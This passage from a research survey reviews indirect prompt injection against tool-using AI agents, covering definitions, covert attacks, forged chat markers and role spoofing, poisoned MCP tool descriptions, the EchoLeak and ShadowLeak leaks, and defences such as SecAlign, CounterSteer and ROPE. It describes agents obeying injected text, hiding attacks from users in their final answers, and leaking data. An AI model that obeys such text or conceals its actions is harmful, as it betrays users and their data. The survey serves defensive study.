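Zhang and colleagues define injection by whether a source has authority over the decision. Many other definitions look for instructions hidden in data. In *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) show that this is a poor test even when the attack is a command. One of them reviewed all 45 attack goals in two benchmarks and thought of a plausible situation for each in which a user would request the same action. For example, splitting a $30,000 transfer into parts below $10,000 looks suspicious, but someone with a daily transfer limit might do it to make a down payment.

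Siu and colleagues define indirect injection by who issued the command. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) adds that the action must fail to serve the user's task. Under this second condition, an agent does nothing wrong when it follows a recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F, even though the recipe's author has no authority over it. Both definitions assume the agent followed an instruction, so neither clearly covers a buyer who only states a false refund total. Zhang and colleagues extend the test of authority to cover claims as well as commands.

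The extension raises the question of how to treat true claims. Kariyappa and colleagues hold that a restaurant oversteps its authority by stating its own platform rating, even if the rating is correct. In the Amazon benchmark, a claim is an attack only if relying on it would lead to a different outcome than relying on the source the user named.

An agent can reject this kind of injection if it knows who gets to decide, but it normally needs independent evidence that a claim is false to reject ordinary misinformation.

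Every user request in the Amazon benchmark either settles the disputed decision or names the source that settles it, but people's requests often do neither. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Suppose the user's only instruction to the agent was to deal with travel refunds. If the sender invented the approval, the email is an attack, because the sender has no authority to approve the refund.

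If the approval is real, the sender is honestly reporting someone else's decision. But the email is still meant to influence a decision that isn't the sender's to make, so Zhang and colleagues' definition, read literally, would count it as an attack too. The definition would have to distinguish reporting a decision from making one to avoid this. The agent would then have to find out whether the report is true, which it can't do from the email alone. Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases from their benchmark, though they accept that some may be prompt injection.

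Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an agent in this position faces an unavoidable trade-off. If an attack and an honest request look identical to the agent and it can't check the claim, it must act on both with the same probability, p, so it carries out a share p of the attacks and turns down a share 1 − p of the honest requests. An agent that fell for 5% of these attacks would turn down 95% of the honest requests. Checking the claim, for example by asking the department head, removes the problem. The proof doesn't show how often agents will face claims they can't check.

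Software that looks only at the email has little evidence for judging whether it is an attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote pairs of emails that differed in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had authorisation or made a neutral request. Two injection detectors had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two versions apart, where 0.5 is chance.

They also had an attacker model revise its emails after each failure, in up to three series of 15 attempts. It got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an email without the user's permission in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its most common method was to invent evidence that the user had already agreed. The best of these emails also worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 without further changes.

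### Attacks that the final answer hides

A user who reads only the agent's final answer can't notice an attack that the answer doesn't mention. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) calls a successful attack covert if the answer doesn't reveal it and overt if it does. The usual attack success rate counts both. The paper's attacks use commands rather than false facts, but they show how an agent can complete the user's task without reporting what else it has done.

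Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful attacks. In 67.7% of the covert attacks, the agent returned to the user's task after carrying out the attacker's. In 70.9% of the overt attacks, it went straight from the attacker's task to its final answer. Their explanation is that the final answer tends to describe whatever the agent did last.

They then designed an attack that poses as a follow-up from the user and sends the agent back to the original task afterwards. Without a defence, it produced these results:

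| Model | All successes | Covert successes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.5% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% |

An older attack had almost the same success rate against Llama, 32.1%, but only 2.6% of attempts were covert. The two attacks would look equally dangerous if compared by success rate alone. Defences usually made successes rarer without making the remaining ones easier to notice. For example, checking whether each tool call served the user's task cut the new attack's success rate against Qwen3 to 11.2%, but nearly all of those successes were covert. All four models are now old, and another language model classified which answers revealed the attack.

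*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which attacks generally had to succeed and stay concealed from the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. But participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and the rest count as failures, so the rates also depend on how often participants chose to submit.

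Task tampering can go unnoticed without such concealment, because the agent takes no extra action that it would need to omit from its answer. In the refund dispute, the agent can truthfully report that it refunded $1,074.99. That answer might count as overt by Lee and colleagues' measure, since it contains the figure that the attacker introduced. A user who doesn't know that the order record authorised $899.99 would still see nothing wrong.

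## Forged messages and injection in deployed agents

Someone who can only send an agent an email can still make part of that email look like a message from the agent's user. The email tool might return Northfield's invoice, followed by what looks like the end of the tool result and a new message from the office manager telling the agent to pay Mallory. If the agent accepts the forgery, it treats the order as the manager's, and its training to ignore commands in tool results doesn't help. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, call this role spoofing.

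An attacker can also forge a tool result. *SoK* (2026), which catalogues injection techniques, lists this separately from forged user messages. In its example, a line labelled as a tool result gives Mallory's address as the forwarding address for mail. A user trying to get around a developer's spending limit could type a similar line with a fake approval from the program that checks payments.

Text that passes for a user message gains the authority to give instructions, while text that passes for a tool result doesn't, since tool results rank lowest, but models may be more likely to believe it. Yang and colleagues found that models repeated wrong numbers far more often when they came from a code executor than from a user, so a model might more readily believe a user who convincingly imitated program output. The main experiments on forgery use fake user and system messages and don't measure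 this effect.

### Who writes the real markers

The software that hosts a model writes the markers between messages, and an attacker controls only the characters in their own text. But the host can turn those characters into a real marker by mistake. In Qwen3, the marker that opens a message is written as 12 characters. The tokenizer, which converts text to tokens, can encode them as the single reserved token that opens every genuine message or as six ordinary tokens, and a log shows the same text in both cases.

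Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that whoever runs the server chooses how to encode a marker written inside a tool result. vLLM, a common program for serving models, turns the marker into the reserved token. An option in Hugging Face's tokenizers encodes it as ordinary text instead, much as a web form escapes quotation marks to prevent SQL injection.

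Zhan and colleagues measured the difference with 400 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool result contains an instruction for the agent to call a harmful tool. Their forged text closed the tool result, opened a system message with the attacker's instruction, and then opened a user message. The table shows how often each model called the attacker's tool.

| Model | Reserved tokens | Same characters as ordinary tokens | Role names in plain words |
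|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

Encoding markers as ordinary text also makes the prompt longer, but adding the same number of tokens elsewhere changed the success rate by less than two points. The reserved token therefore accounted for most of the forgery's success in three of the four models. Qwen3 could recognise the forged message from its text, apparently by reasoning about it. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed Qwen3's reasoning, the success rate with ordinary tokens fell to 35.8%.

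The Hugging Face option covers only tokens that a model's configuration declares special, and the configurations of 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face left out the markers for tool calls and tool results. In the tested models that had such markers, forgeries built only from them succeeded 9.4 to 19.9 percentage points more often when the markers kept their reserved tokens. A host therefore has to escape the tool markers too.

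An attacker can still succeed against complete escaping by trying different spellings of the markers. Zhan and colleagues tried more than 100 spellings for each model, none of which produced a reserved token. Against Llama, the best spelling succeeded 92.2% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an attack on an unprotected host. In three of the four models, the best spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token that the model represents in a similar way. These tests cover self-hosted models. A company that sells access to its model normally handles the tokenizing, and outsiders can't compare the two encodings.

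### Imitation in plain text

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured how much more often an injection succeeds when it imitates a chat format. Inside a tool result, they formatted an attention-grabbing opening as a system message and the attacker's order as a user message. This raised the average success rate across six open models from 15.1% to 45.9% on InjecAgent and from 5.2% to 32.1% on AgentDojo. A longer forgery contained a whole conversation in which the user explains why the action is necessary and the assistant agrees to it. It succeeded 52.3% of the time on InjecAgent, compared with an average of 7.7% for the same conversations with plain role names.

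These results don't separate the effect of the markers' appearance from the effect of real reserved tokens. The tests on commercial models are more informative about appearance, because Chang and colleagues didn't know those models' markers and borrowed the formats of open models. On InjecAgent, the Qwen3 format raised the attack success rate from 9.6% to 31.7% against GPT-4o and from 1.4% to 27.4% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AgentDojo, it raised the rate against Gemini only from 8.2% to 10.1%.

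Chang and colleagues infer that the commercial formats resemble the open ones. The models may also have learned to recognise chat formats in general. In tests on three open models, the attacks still succeeded more often than ordinary injections after random edits to a tenth of the characters in the markers, so a filter that deletes only exact copies of the markers would miss many forgeries.

Edelman and colleagues tested newer models with forged messages that couldn't contain reserved tokens. To find out whether a model treats a forged message like a real one, they also measured how often it did the same task when the user asked for it. Some of the tasks were plainly malicious, and models often failed to complete them even when the request really came from the user. The table covers office tasks from AgentDojo.

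| Model | Forged user asked | Real user asked | Forged as a share of real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

Opus 5 followed forged messages about as often as real ones. It is probably no more likely to follow the forged ones, since equal rates (a ratio of 100%) are within the margin of error.

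The forgery gave the real result of the tool call, then imitated the assistant's reply to that result. Next, it added a fake user message asking the agent to repeat the call before doing the attacker's task. It ended with a fake repeat of the call and the start of its output. The host's genuine closing marker then appeared to close the fake output. To write this, an attacker would need a good idea of what the user had asked for.

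The attackers in these tests could insert any characters, which real tools often prevent. Edelman and colleagues therefore repeated the test with tool results in YAML and JSON, data formats that escape characters such as line breaks. GPT-5.4 still followed forged messages 87% as often as real ones in YAML and 83% as often in JSON. The ratio for Opus 5 in JSON was 84%.

In a separate test, the user's task and the attacker's came from the same pool of everyday requests, such as forwarding an email, so the attacker's task didn't look suspicious. The forgeries succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

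Blocking reserved tokens doesn't stop these attacks because models also infer roles from style and layout, which nearly always match the real markers in training. Training against one cue doesn't necessarily protect against the other. Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 27B to resist text that merely sounded like another role, but it still treated forgeries in Qwen's own message format as real. Training it on fake markers didn't help it resist misleading style.

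### Malicious tool servers

An attacker who supplies a tool can put commands in the tool's description, without forging a message. This is called tool poisoning. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends the names and descriptions of its tools, and the host puts them in the model's context before the user asks for anything.

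*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests agents against poisoned tool descriptions, using 45 real servers with 353 tools. In one case, a user asks the agent to create a file. In the description of a tool named "security_check", the attacker has written that the agent must read the user's private login key before any file operation. The agent then uses a legitimate file tool to read the key, and the poisoned tool never runs. In other cases, the attack changes a detail of the user's request, such as the recipient of an email.

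Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, with a high of 72.8% for o1-mini. Attacks that changed a detail succeeded most often, at 46.7%, perhaps because the agent still appeared to be doing the user's task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but still in less than 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the agent ignored the description. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Wang and colleagues counted requested tool calls without running them, so the rates are a poor guide to current products.

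An attack written for tool results may not work in a tool description. When Wang and colleagues moved commands from InjecAgent into tool descriptions, the commands succeeded against Qwen3 8B with reasoning 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. A command in a tool result arrives just before the model's next action, but a description is in the context from the start, so an effective attack there has to specify when its command applies.

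*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tests two ways to get an agent to use a malicious tool through WebMCP, which lets web pages offer tools to agents. A misleading description led three models to call the malicious tool 59% of the time on average, and they still completed 81% of tasks. Attacks that interfered with which tools were present succeeded 94% to 100% of the time, but the completion rate fell below 20%. If a malicious tool has displaced the honest one, a high attack success rate is weak evidence of how much the model trusts descriptions.

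Asking the user to approve each tool call gives limited protection. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) describes how Cline, a coding agent, shows the user a tool's description before running the tool. A user might notice an odd command there. But in the MCPTox attacks the agent calls a legitimate tool, so the approval screen would show that tool's description and not the poisoned one.

A malicious server can also bypass the model. *MCPSecBench* (2025) includes a vulnerable version of mcp-remote, a program that connects agents to MCP servers. A flaw in that version, CVE-2025-6514, lets a malicious server run commands on the user's computer. A more sceptical model wouldn't prevent this, because mcp-remote runs the commands without involving the model.

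### When the host assigns the wrong role

The host can also give an outsider the user's authority without any forgery. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, found this in OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines and can reach through chat apps. They installed it on a real server with working email, chat and web access and a small cryptocurrency wallet, then ran 169 attacks with each of five models. The attackers' goals included stealing files, disabling the firewall and sending money.

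| Model | Group chat (15 cases) | Email (50) | Local document (50) | Code repository (4) | Online tutorial (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

In the group chats, a stranger addressed the agent and asked for the harmful action. By default, OpenClaw accepted requests from anyone in the group. Zhao and colleagues read its code and found that it added group messages to the conversation with the role "user" and tool output with the role "toolResult". A stranger's request therefore reached the model under the same role as the owner's. Because OpenClaw assigned this role before the model read the message, even a model that followed the instruction hierarchy perfectly would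 have given the stranger's request the owner's rank.

Zhao and colleagues call the role one principal cause, but the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from it. They didn't rerun the attacks with group messages labelled as tool results. The attacks also differed in form, since those in group chats were direct requests and those in emails and documents used ten kinds of disguise. The table does show that replacing the model with another of these five wouldn't have fixed the problem.

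In the code repository case, too, the model didn't have to obey any text, because the attacker's package ran harmful code as soon as the agent imported it during a coding task. Because there were only four cases, Zhao and colleagues treat the result as a warning of severe failures, not an estimate of how common they are.

The document attacks partly test whether a model can judge delegated authority. The user asked the agent to complete the items on a to-do list in order, and the attacker had added text to that list. This may help explain why the attacks succeeded half the time with GLM-5. But in the tutorial test, users also asked the agent to follow the steps on the page, and four of the five models resisted every attack.

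One of the disguised emails contained a fake system log, a fake tool result marked "complete" and a passage imitating the model's own reasoning. The published rates combine all ten disguises, so they don't show whether the fake tool result helped the attack.

### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

In two documented cases, researchers found a flaw in a commercial product and demonstrated how an injection could lead to a data leak.

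In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Reddy and Gujral's paper *EchoLeak* (2025) traces the attack from an email that an outsider sends to an employee. The employee doesn't have to open it. When they later ask Copilot a work question, Copilot may retrieve the email along with internal documents.

In the email, the attacker told Copilot to gather confidential information and put it in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. The attacker also told Copilot not to mention the email, "for compliance". This false reason supported a command, so the attack made some use of Copilot's trust in factual claims as well as its obedience.

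The attack had to pass three protections. Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email, which was worded like a normal request to an employee. A filter removed web links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in a less common style. A browser rule blocked images from unknown sites but allowed a Microsoft Teams service, which would fetch any address the attacker gave it.

Obeying instructions in an email could leak data because Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, and its answers could trigger requests to outside servers. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot also began to strip images and less common links from incoming external content. These changes block one way for data to leak, but they don't make the model less likely to obey instructions in an email.

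Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection used to extract data from a production AI system. However, Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against its customers.

The ShadowLeak attack affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that investigates a question over many steps, when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an email with visually hidden instructions to find sensitive information in the inbox and visit a web address containing it. The agent was allowed to browse the web, so it followed the instructions and sent the information out by visiting the address. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

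In EchoLeak, the employee's software started the request, and the Teams service passed it on to the attacker. In ShadowLeak, the request started on the computers that run ChatGPT, so an employer monitoring its staff's browsers and machines might not see it. The attack would have failed if the agent had lacked either access to the inbox or the freedom to visit any address, but many research tasks need both.

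### Injection rates by channel

Some of the system cards that AI companies publish to describe how they tested a new model include how often injection attacks succeed. VentureBeat compared what four companies had published by spring 2026. Anthropic gave results for tool use, coding, computer use (where the model controls a screen) and web browsing. OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks through connectors, which link a model to services such as email. Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3, and Meta used the AgentDojo benchmark.

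The detailed figures therefore come mostly from Anthropic. Some of the results in the table are for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat took from the model's February 2026 system card. The others come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests. Safeguards are protections outside the model. A dash means neither source gives a figure.

| Channel | Model | Attempts | No safeguards | With safeguards |
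|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | 200 | 0% | – |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Computer use | Mythos Preview | 1 | 0.4% | – |
| Browser | Opus 4.6 | – | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Browser | Sonnet 4.6 | – | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Browser | Mythos Preview | – | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The same model could resist every attack in one channel and fail most of the time in another. The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 in computer use had an independent 17.8% chance of succeeding, an attacker would succeed within 20 attempts 98% of the time. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others, which an average rate does not show.

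Attack success rates from different reports may not measure the same thing. In browser tests published in November 2025, Anthropic reported 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards, a tenth of the later figure for Opus 4.6. The older figure is the share of all attacks the model encountered that succeeded, with up to 100 attempts in each test environment. The newer figures appear to be the share of environments where at least one attack succeeded, since Mythos Preview's 0.7% is one in 148. If one of 100 attempts succeeded in every environment, the rate would be 1% by the first method and 100% by the second.

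Rates have fallen since then. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports large gains over Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test from the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result is strong evidence that Opus 5 resists the attacks tested, but it is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios.

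Yet Edelman and colleagues found that Opus 5 followed forged user messages about as often as real ones. Both results can be correct, because Anthropic tested browsing in its own software, while Edelman and colleagues placed a complete fake conversation in simulated office tools. A low rate in a system card therefore applies to the channel, attacks and safeguards tested, and a developer who connects the same model to other tools may get a very different result.

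### Why incidents give no base rate

The chance that an agent's task ends in a successful attack is the product of two numbers:

P(harm) = P(the task meets an attack) × P(the attack succeeds, if met).

System cards estimate how often attacks succeed, but only for attacks that testers chose. Incident reports can't show how often tasks meet an attack, because they don't count the tasks that agents completed safely or the attacks that agents ignored. If one task in 100,000 met an attack and 2% of attacks succeeded, one task in five million would end in harm. If one task in 100 met an attack, one in 5,000 would end in harm with the same model.

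The count of successful attacks is also unreliable. EchoLeak included an instruction for Copilot to hide the attack's source, and an employee would have seen at most a broken image. ShadowLeak could run without leaving a trace on the user's machine. If an agent pays Northfield's false bill for $4,800, the company may record the payment as an ordinary accounting mistake or never notice it. Victims who notice an attack may keep it private.

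Published cases also reflect what researchers look for. A flaw that leaks a company's files gets a public entry and a severity score, but a wrong figure that an agent accepts as true usually gets neither. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Both scores measure how much damage the flaw could do, regardless of how often anyone exploited it.

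## Tests of defences for tool-using agents

A defence can act on the text a tool returns, on the model that reads it, or on the actions the model proposes. A useful test reports how often attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes. Most tests use planted commands, so they mainly measure whether the agent follows instructions in tool results and reveal much less about whether it accepts false facts.

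### Marking text from outside

Spotlighting marks external text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. In one version, software encloses each tool result in delimiters such as « and », and the prompt tells the model to ignore any commands between them. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) tested this version on the AgentDojo benchmark with three open models and an attack that presents its command as an important message. The attack succeeded 22% to 30% of the time without a defence and 13% to 25% with spotlighting. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed with spotlighting was 8 percentage points higher for one model, 1 point higher for another and 3 points lower for the third.

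Spotlighting is easy to add, but it leaves the command in the prompt and works only if the model ignores it. In the invoice case, the delimiters would enclose the whole email from the supplier, Northfield. The warning might stop the agent from obeying an order to pay Mallory instead, but it would not help the agent detect that an amount of $4,800 is false.

### Training a model to separate data from instructions

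SecAlign trains the model itself to ignore commands in external data. Each of its training examples combines two unrelated tasks. In one example, the user asks for a recipe for a named dish, and the data contains "Omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred response is an omelette recipe, and the rejected response answers the yoga question.

Training uses direct preference optimisation, with the loss

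L = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]).

y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a response to this prompt, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, and β sets the strength of the preference. At the start, the two models are identical, so the loss is about 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the recipe and halving that of the yoga answer would reduce the loss to about 0.22.

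*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that SecAlign training made a larger model much worse as an agent. Llama 3.3 70B completed 59.8% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before the training and 6.2% after it. The training had always put the planted command at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction. In an agent's prompt, the last instruction was often the user's request, and the model returned an empty response.

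Their revised recipe, Meta-SecAlign, puts about half of the planted commands at the start of the data. It also uses the original model's own answers as the preferred and rejected responses, so that the model doesn't have to imitate another model's style. On AgentDojo, it produced these results:

| Model | Attack success before | After | Tasks completed before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7% | 1.9% | 59.8% | 84.5% |
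| Qwen3.6 27B | 26.7% | 2.2% | 89.7% | 87.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.9% | 1.2% | 56.7% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.4% | 0.7% | 43.3% | 42.3% |

Llama 3.3 70B, which had often failed to produce a usable tool call or had repeated calls in a loop, was the only model to complete many more tasks. The other three lost one or two points.

Like instruction hierarchy training, this doesn't make a model more sceptical of facts, because the model learns to ignore the yoga question but keep "Omelette". It should therefore be less likely to pay Mallory but just as likely to pay $4,800.

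### Cleaning tool results

Another approach removes the command before the agent reads it. Yu, Cheng and Liu propose a method in which a language model first specifies the data it expects from a tool call, including the format and the limits on the values. When the result arrives, a language model extracts only the data that fits. For an invoice, this might be a payee and an amount.

Extraction works less well when the agent needs a long text, such as an email to summarise. A second step therefore gives the text to a model and checks whether it tries to call a tool. If it does, a model removes the words that triggered the call. The table compares the two steps combined against spotlighting, under the attack that poses as an important message. "Tasks" is the share of tasks completed without an attack.

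| Model | Measure | No defence | Spotlighting | Parsing and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | attack success | 26.4% | 23.3% | 0.5% |
| | tasks | 61.9% | 70.1% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | attack success | 22.2% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| | tasks | 49.5% | 50.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | attack success | 29.8% | 25.1% | 0.1% |
| | tasks | 83.5% | 80.4% | 45.4% |

The cleaning stopped nearly all the attacks, but two of the models completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks as before. The cleaning model sometimes misclassified normal data as a trigger and deleted information the agent needed.

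Yu, Cheng and Liu acknowledge that a false value in the right format gets through. In their example, a user asks to pay Doctor John, and a tool result gives an attacker's address as his. The agent calls the expected payment tool, so the call looks normal. The $4,800 bill would also get through unless the model had set a lower limit in advance, which would require some idea of Northfield's prices.

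Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, reduce the cost by cleaning only when a tool result seems to have taken control. Before a consequential action, their software calculates the kind of signal that Ahad and colleagues examined. It measures the influence of each part of the context, X, on the proposed action, Y, as

Δ(X) = log P(Y | full context) − log P(Y | context without X).

If a tool result's influence exceeds the user's by more than a chosen margin, a model removes the instructions from that result but keeps the facts. The software also deletes the agent's earlier reasoning, which may already repeat the attacker's command. Kim and colleagues report near-zero attack success on two benchmarks, with task completion and speed close to those of an undefended agent.

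Legitimate values also shift this kind of signal, so an accurate invoice might trigger the cleaning. This would do little harm if the cleaner kept the $480, but such a cleaner would also keep a false $4,800.

### Steering the model while it reads

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence that changes the model's internal state instead of its training or input. Russinovich compared pairs of runs in which a model did or didn't follow a planted command, and averaged the differences between its internal states to get a direction. A direction can predict whether an attack will succeed without affecting the outcome, so he also tested whether subtracting it made the model follow fewer planted commands. Two candidate directions separated successful attacks from unsuccessful ones well but failed tests of this kind.

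While the model reads a tool result, the software changes the state h of every token in it to

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖,

where d is the direction, σ its typical scale and α the strength of the edit. The formula turns the state away from "follow this" without changing its length. The edit applies to the whole result, so the software doesn't have to detect an attack, but it does need access to the model's internals.

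Russinovich tested five open models on 180 AgentDojo attacks. "Tasks kept" is the number of ordinary tasks completed with the defence, as a percentage of the number completed without it.

| Model | Attack success before | After | Tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
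| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

Steering can reduce performance more when the model has to reason about the steered text. When Russinovich put test questions in that text, GPT-OSS-20B's score fell by 10.8 points on multiple-choice questions and 15.2 points on a test of following precise instructions, but didn't change on maths word problems.

CounterSteer is weaker against attacks that keep the tool the user wanted but change one of the values sent to it, such as an order to pay Mallory instead of Northfield. Russinovich tried up to 24 wordings of such an attack on each of 18 cases. Without a defence, every case had at least one wording that worked. That fell to 13 cases with CounterSteer and one with a version of SecAlign trained for the same model. Bland corrections to a value worked better than forceful orders.

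Neither defence worked well against false facts about payments. An attacker that could revise its texts succeeded in about 46% of banking cases against CounterSteer and 47% against SecAlign. The successful text was a fake line item in a bill and contained no instruction. It resembles the invoice with the false $4,800, and it supports the prediction that suppressing commands leaves the model's trust in facts largely intact.

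### Checking where a value came from

A provenance defence lets the model read everything but restricts which values can be used in consequential actions. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program and records the source of each value the program handles. For the invoice, the program might find Northfield's email, read the amount and pay Northfield that amount. An order in the email can't add Mallory to the program, but the program can still use a false amount from the email.

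The fixed program makes CaMeL hard to use for open-ended work. Agents using it completed few ordinary tasks in Zhang and colleagues' tests. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark of coding, shopping and everyday tasks that often require an agent to change its plan, and the agents completed none of them.

ROPE, their own defence, sets rules for values instead of fixing a plan:

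1. Before deployment, a model lists the tools that change something or send data out, and the values through which each could do harm. People review the list and its default rules.
2. For each task, a model reads the user's request and trusted account information, but no tool results. It decides which sources may supply each sensitive value.
3. As the agent works, ordinary software labels each text by its source. The permitted sources can include the user's request, an authenticated sender the user named and protected fields in the user's own records.
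4. Before a consequential call, the software checks each sensitive value and blocks the call if a value breaks its rule.

For a rule m that restricts sources, the allowed values are

Allowed(m) = {v : v appears whole in a text from a source that m permits}.

"Whole" means that 480 doesn't match part of 4800. No language model takes part in this final check, so an attacker can't get a forbidden value through by rewording an email. Ma, Xiao and colleagues prove this assuming that the platform labels sources correctly and the list of sensitive values is complete.

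On AgentDyn, ROPE cut the success rate of a fixed attack on GPT-4o mini from 49.6% to 0.3%. With ROPE, the agent completed 36.7% of ordinary tasks, down from 46.7%. With DRIFT, which checks actions against a plan, it completed 18.3%. Across four models, the attack success rate with ROPE was 0.2% to 0.3%.

Claude Opus 4.8 set the rules in these tests. When Gemini 3 Flash set them instead, the attack success rate rose to 5.8%. Forbidding the model to loosen the default rules reduced the rate to zero for every model tested, but the agent completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of ordinary tasks when one of the cheaper models set the rules.

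ROPE can also block legitimate tasks. In one test, a user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it according to the instructions inside. The recipient's account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have altered, so ROPE refused the payment, just as it would have if the number had been an attacker's. Across both benchmarks, ROPE refused at least one action in 96 of the failed ordinary tasks, and in 83 of those the necessary value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written.

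A provenance rule doesn't check whether a permitted source is right. If the rule allows Northfield to state the amount, the software would allow both a correct $480 and a false $4,800 in an authenticated email, because the sender and the place where the amount appears are the same.

The rule could require the amount to match the company's purchase order. It would then block $4,800, but it would also block a legitimate bill after a price rise, and it would allow a wrong amount if the purchase order contained the same mistake. Some values, such as a total that the agent calculates, are hard to check even this way because they may not appear in any source.

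### The invoice under each defence

None of these tests used the Northfield invoice, so the table gives predictions based on how each defence works and how it performed against similar attacks.

| Defence | Order to pay Mallory instead | False amount of $4,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Unreliable | Doesn't stop it |
| SecAlign | Stops most fixed attacks | Doesn't stop it |
| Parsing and checking | Stops it if the cleaner recognises a command, but not if the email simply names Mallory as payee | Stops it only if the amount breaks a limit set in advance |
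| CounterSteer | Makes it less likely to work | Doesn't stop it |
| CaMeL | Stops it if the program takes the payee from the request | Doesn't stop it if the program takes the amount from the email |
| ROPE | Stops it unless the rule lets this email name the payee | Stops it only if the amount must come from another source |

The first four defences mainly limit the power of tool results to instruct the model. CaMeL and ROPE limit what a source may decide, whether its text is a command or a claim, so they can also stop some false claims. Comparing a value with a trusted record checks the value itself, but this check is only as reliable as the record.

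### Attackers who adapt

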